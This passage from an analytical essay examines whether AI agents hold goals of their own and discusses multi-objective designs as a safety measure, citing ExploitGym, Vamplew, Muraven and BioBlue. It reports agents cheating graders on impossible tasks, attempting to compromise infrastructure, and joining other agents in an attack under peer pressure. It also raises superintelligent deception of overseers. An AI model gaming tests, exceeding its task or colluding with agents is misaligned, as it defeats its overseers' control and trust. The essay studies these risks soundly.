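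Training in teamwork could explain this concern for others, as the *Social Europe* essay says. But an origin in training does not settle whether a goal is the agent's own, just as a childhood need for closeness does not settle whether an adult's ambitions are her own. If every trained motive counted as the developers' motive, no trained system could ever choose an end, and if none did, even the CoinRun agent would have chosen to run to the right. A reasonable standard must include whether the agent evaluated the motive and kept it because of that evaluation. One agent came close when it noted that its task did not require it to help others, that the board was risky, and that keeping a discovery to itself might still be unfair. However, this is a single passage of reasoning, and it could reflect how people write about fairness.

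The refusals are a problem for the essay because they are the behaviour its own test requires. Each copy had read different messages and reached a different point in its work, so variation between copies does not show that the refusals were random. Researchers could restart an agent many times from the moment it learned of the attack, changing only the target. If it refused in 5% of runs for both a practice server and a hospital, chance would be a good explanation, but if refusals rose to 60% for the hospital, they would depend on what was at stake.

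OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks in different settings. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This is evidence against the agents having a fixed goal of breaking into systems. It also weakens the case that they held values of their own, because their restraint depended on the software and instructions they were given.

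On the evidence so far, the agents pursued goals that nobody had written down for them, but those goals look like products of training and of one another's messages. The claim that they had "nothing to overcome" is too strong, since the agent that waited for "GO" had at least written down an objection. But the objection did not lead to the new goal that Muraven's model would predict, one that reconciled the task with the harm. Instead, the agent gave in when another agent pressured it.

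### The safety case for several goals

The agents' pursuit of a passing score resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make more. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector, which Silver and colleagues present as a hopeful example, has the same structure. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with separate objectives for safety and ethics would be less dangerous, and not only because a weighted sum of objectives cannot select some compromises.

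One reason is that we can't expect people to specify the right reward at the first attempt. They disagree about ethics, and their priorities change. An agent with separate scores can adapt to such changes, as the gardening robot could when its owner's tastes changed. It can also explain a mistake better, because it can show how much safety it gave up for how much speed, whereas a single-reward agent can report only that its action had the highest expected reward.

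An agent could also use separate scores to decide when to stop. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. It can detect that it lacks information about which trade-off people would want, so it can ask a responsible human or shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision afterwards. An agent on ExploitGym that had scored "pass the test" and "stay within the task" separately might have detected that it was trading one for the other without approval.

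OpenAI's remedy also adds objectives. The company is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If passing earns 1 point and cheating on an impossible task works 30% of the time, cheating earns 0.3 points on average. A second grader that deducts half a point for each cheat it detects, but detects only one in five, lowers that average by 0.1, to 0.2.

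| Situation | Cheating is worth | Stopping is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for stopping | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 points for correctly reporting an impossible task | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same, after the agent learns to cheat successfully half the time | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 |

The new reward works only until the agent becomes better at cheating, which is essentially the same objection Glukhov raises to penalties. The agent must also earn the reward only when it correctly calls a task impossible. If it earned 0.3 for calling any task impossible, it would give up on every solvable task where its chance of success was below 30%.

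Vamplew and colleagues could answer that a strict limit on violations, unlike a sum, would not weaken as the agent's skill grew. But the limit would apply only to violations that the grader caught. If four in five escaped notice, the agent would have committed five times as many as the grader recorded. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, and that giving it several objectives would not guarantee control over it.

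### Muraven's checks and balances

Muraven argues in *Creating Complex Goals* that conflict between an agent's goals would itself be a safeguard. Neglected needs keep growing in his model, so an agent would be very unlikely to pursue one goal and ignore the rest. He points out that even people with severe addictions still look for company, though it may be the company of other addicts. People would therefore have time to intervene if an agent started to favour one goal too heavily. He also expects that an agent that began with a need for human approval would remain responsive to feedback as its goals grew more complex.

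But Muraven admits that the process is chaotic and its outcomes hard to predict. They would depend partly on the agent's first goals and partly on its surroundings, so he compares the developers' job to good parenting. This admission weakens the safety case more than he allows, because developers who can't predict which goals an agent will form can't be sure those goals will be harmless. This is true even if the agent never pursues just one goal. For example, an agent that balanced making paperclips, staples and drawing pins could still use up all the world's steel.

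That example also shows that arguments of this kind rely on two different properties, having several goals and having goals that an agent can satisfy. Keramati and Gutkin's hungry animal stops eating because food has a set point, and it would stop even if food were its only need. Vamplew and colleagues mention a similar idea, satisficing, in which an agent aims for a good enough result instead of the best one. An agent on ExploitGym might have given up, even without a second goal, if it had a limit on how much effort a passing score was worth.

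Muraven adds that a society of many agents with different goals could restrain its more harmful members, as human societies do. The message board was not a fair test of this, because most of its agents were copies of one model trying to get the same thing from the scorer. The veto on the email was the kind of restraint he means. But the agents treated others' participation in the attack as a reason to join, so adding more agents of the same kind would probably have made matters worse.

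### Can language models keep quantities in balance?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can balance goals that someone states plainly. The models controlled simple simulations over long runs. At each step, a model received the current measurements and the reward for its last action, both as text, and chose what to do next. There were four kinds of task:

| Task | What the model has to do |
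|---|---|
| Sustainability | Use a renewable resource without exhausting it |
| One need | Keep one quantity near its target |
| Several needs | Keep several quantities near their targets at the same time |
| Diminishing returns | Divide its effort between goals that have no upper limit but pay less and less |

In the tasks with targets, the reward fell if a quantity was above or below its target. The simulation pushed the quantities off target from time to time, so the model had to keep correcting them.

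The last task distinguishes having several goals from having goals with a limit. Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between two goals, and the reward for each goal is the square root of the effort spent on it. Putting all the effort into one goal gives a reward of √100 = 10, while dividing it equally gives 2 × √50, or about 14.1. More effort on either goal always increases the reward, so neither goal has a point at which the model should stop, but a model that responded correctly to the rewards would still keep the two in balance.

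The models often began well, then drifted into maximising a single objective and ignoring the other objectives or the targets. In an earlier account of the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the failures followed recognisable patterns. The failures began while the models still had plenty of room for more text, so they had not run out of memory. Some trials succeeded throughout, but a model that had switched to maximising usually did not recover.

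This is evidence that describing several goals to a language model is not enough to keep it balanced. Pihlakas and colleagues compare the failures to the runaway maximisers that people have long feared from reinforcement learning. The resemblance may be partly superficial, because a model trained to continue text also tends to repeat its own earlier actions. After it has written "eat" ten times in a row, another "eat" is a likely next word, whatever its food level. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model only the current measurements, without the list of past actions. If the drift disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause. If the model found new and faster ways to raise the same quantity, it would be maximising in a stronger sense.

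*BioBlue* does not refute Muraven or Vamplew and colleagues, because the language models' several goals existed only in the text they read. The rewards did not change their networks, and no internal pressure grew while they neglected a need. By contrast, the simulated animals of Yoshida and colleagues learned to balance two nutrients because the reward for balance had shaped their network. A closer test would train one group of language models on a reward for balance and another on a reward for a single quantity, then give both groups the same new needs over much longer runs. If the first group also drifted towards one goal, training on several needs would offer little protection against that drift. If it kept its balance, researchers could make one need impossible to meet, as many ExploitGym tasks were, and see whether the agents attended to their other needs or kept trying to meet that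 one.
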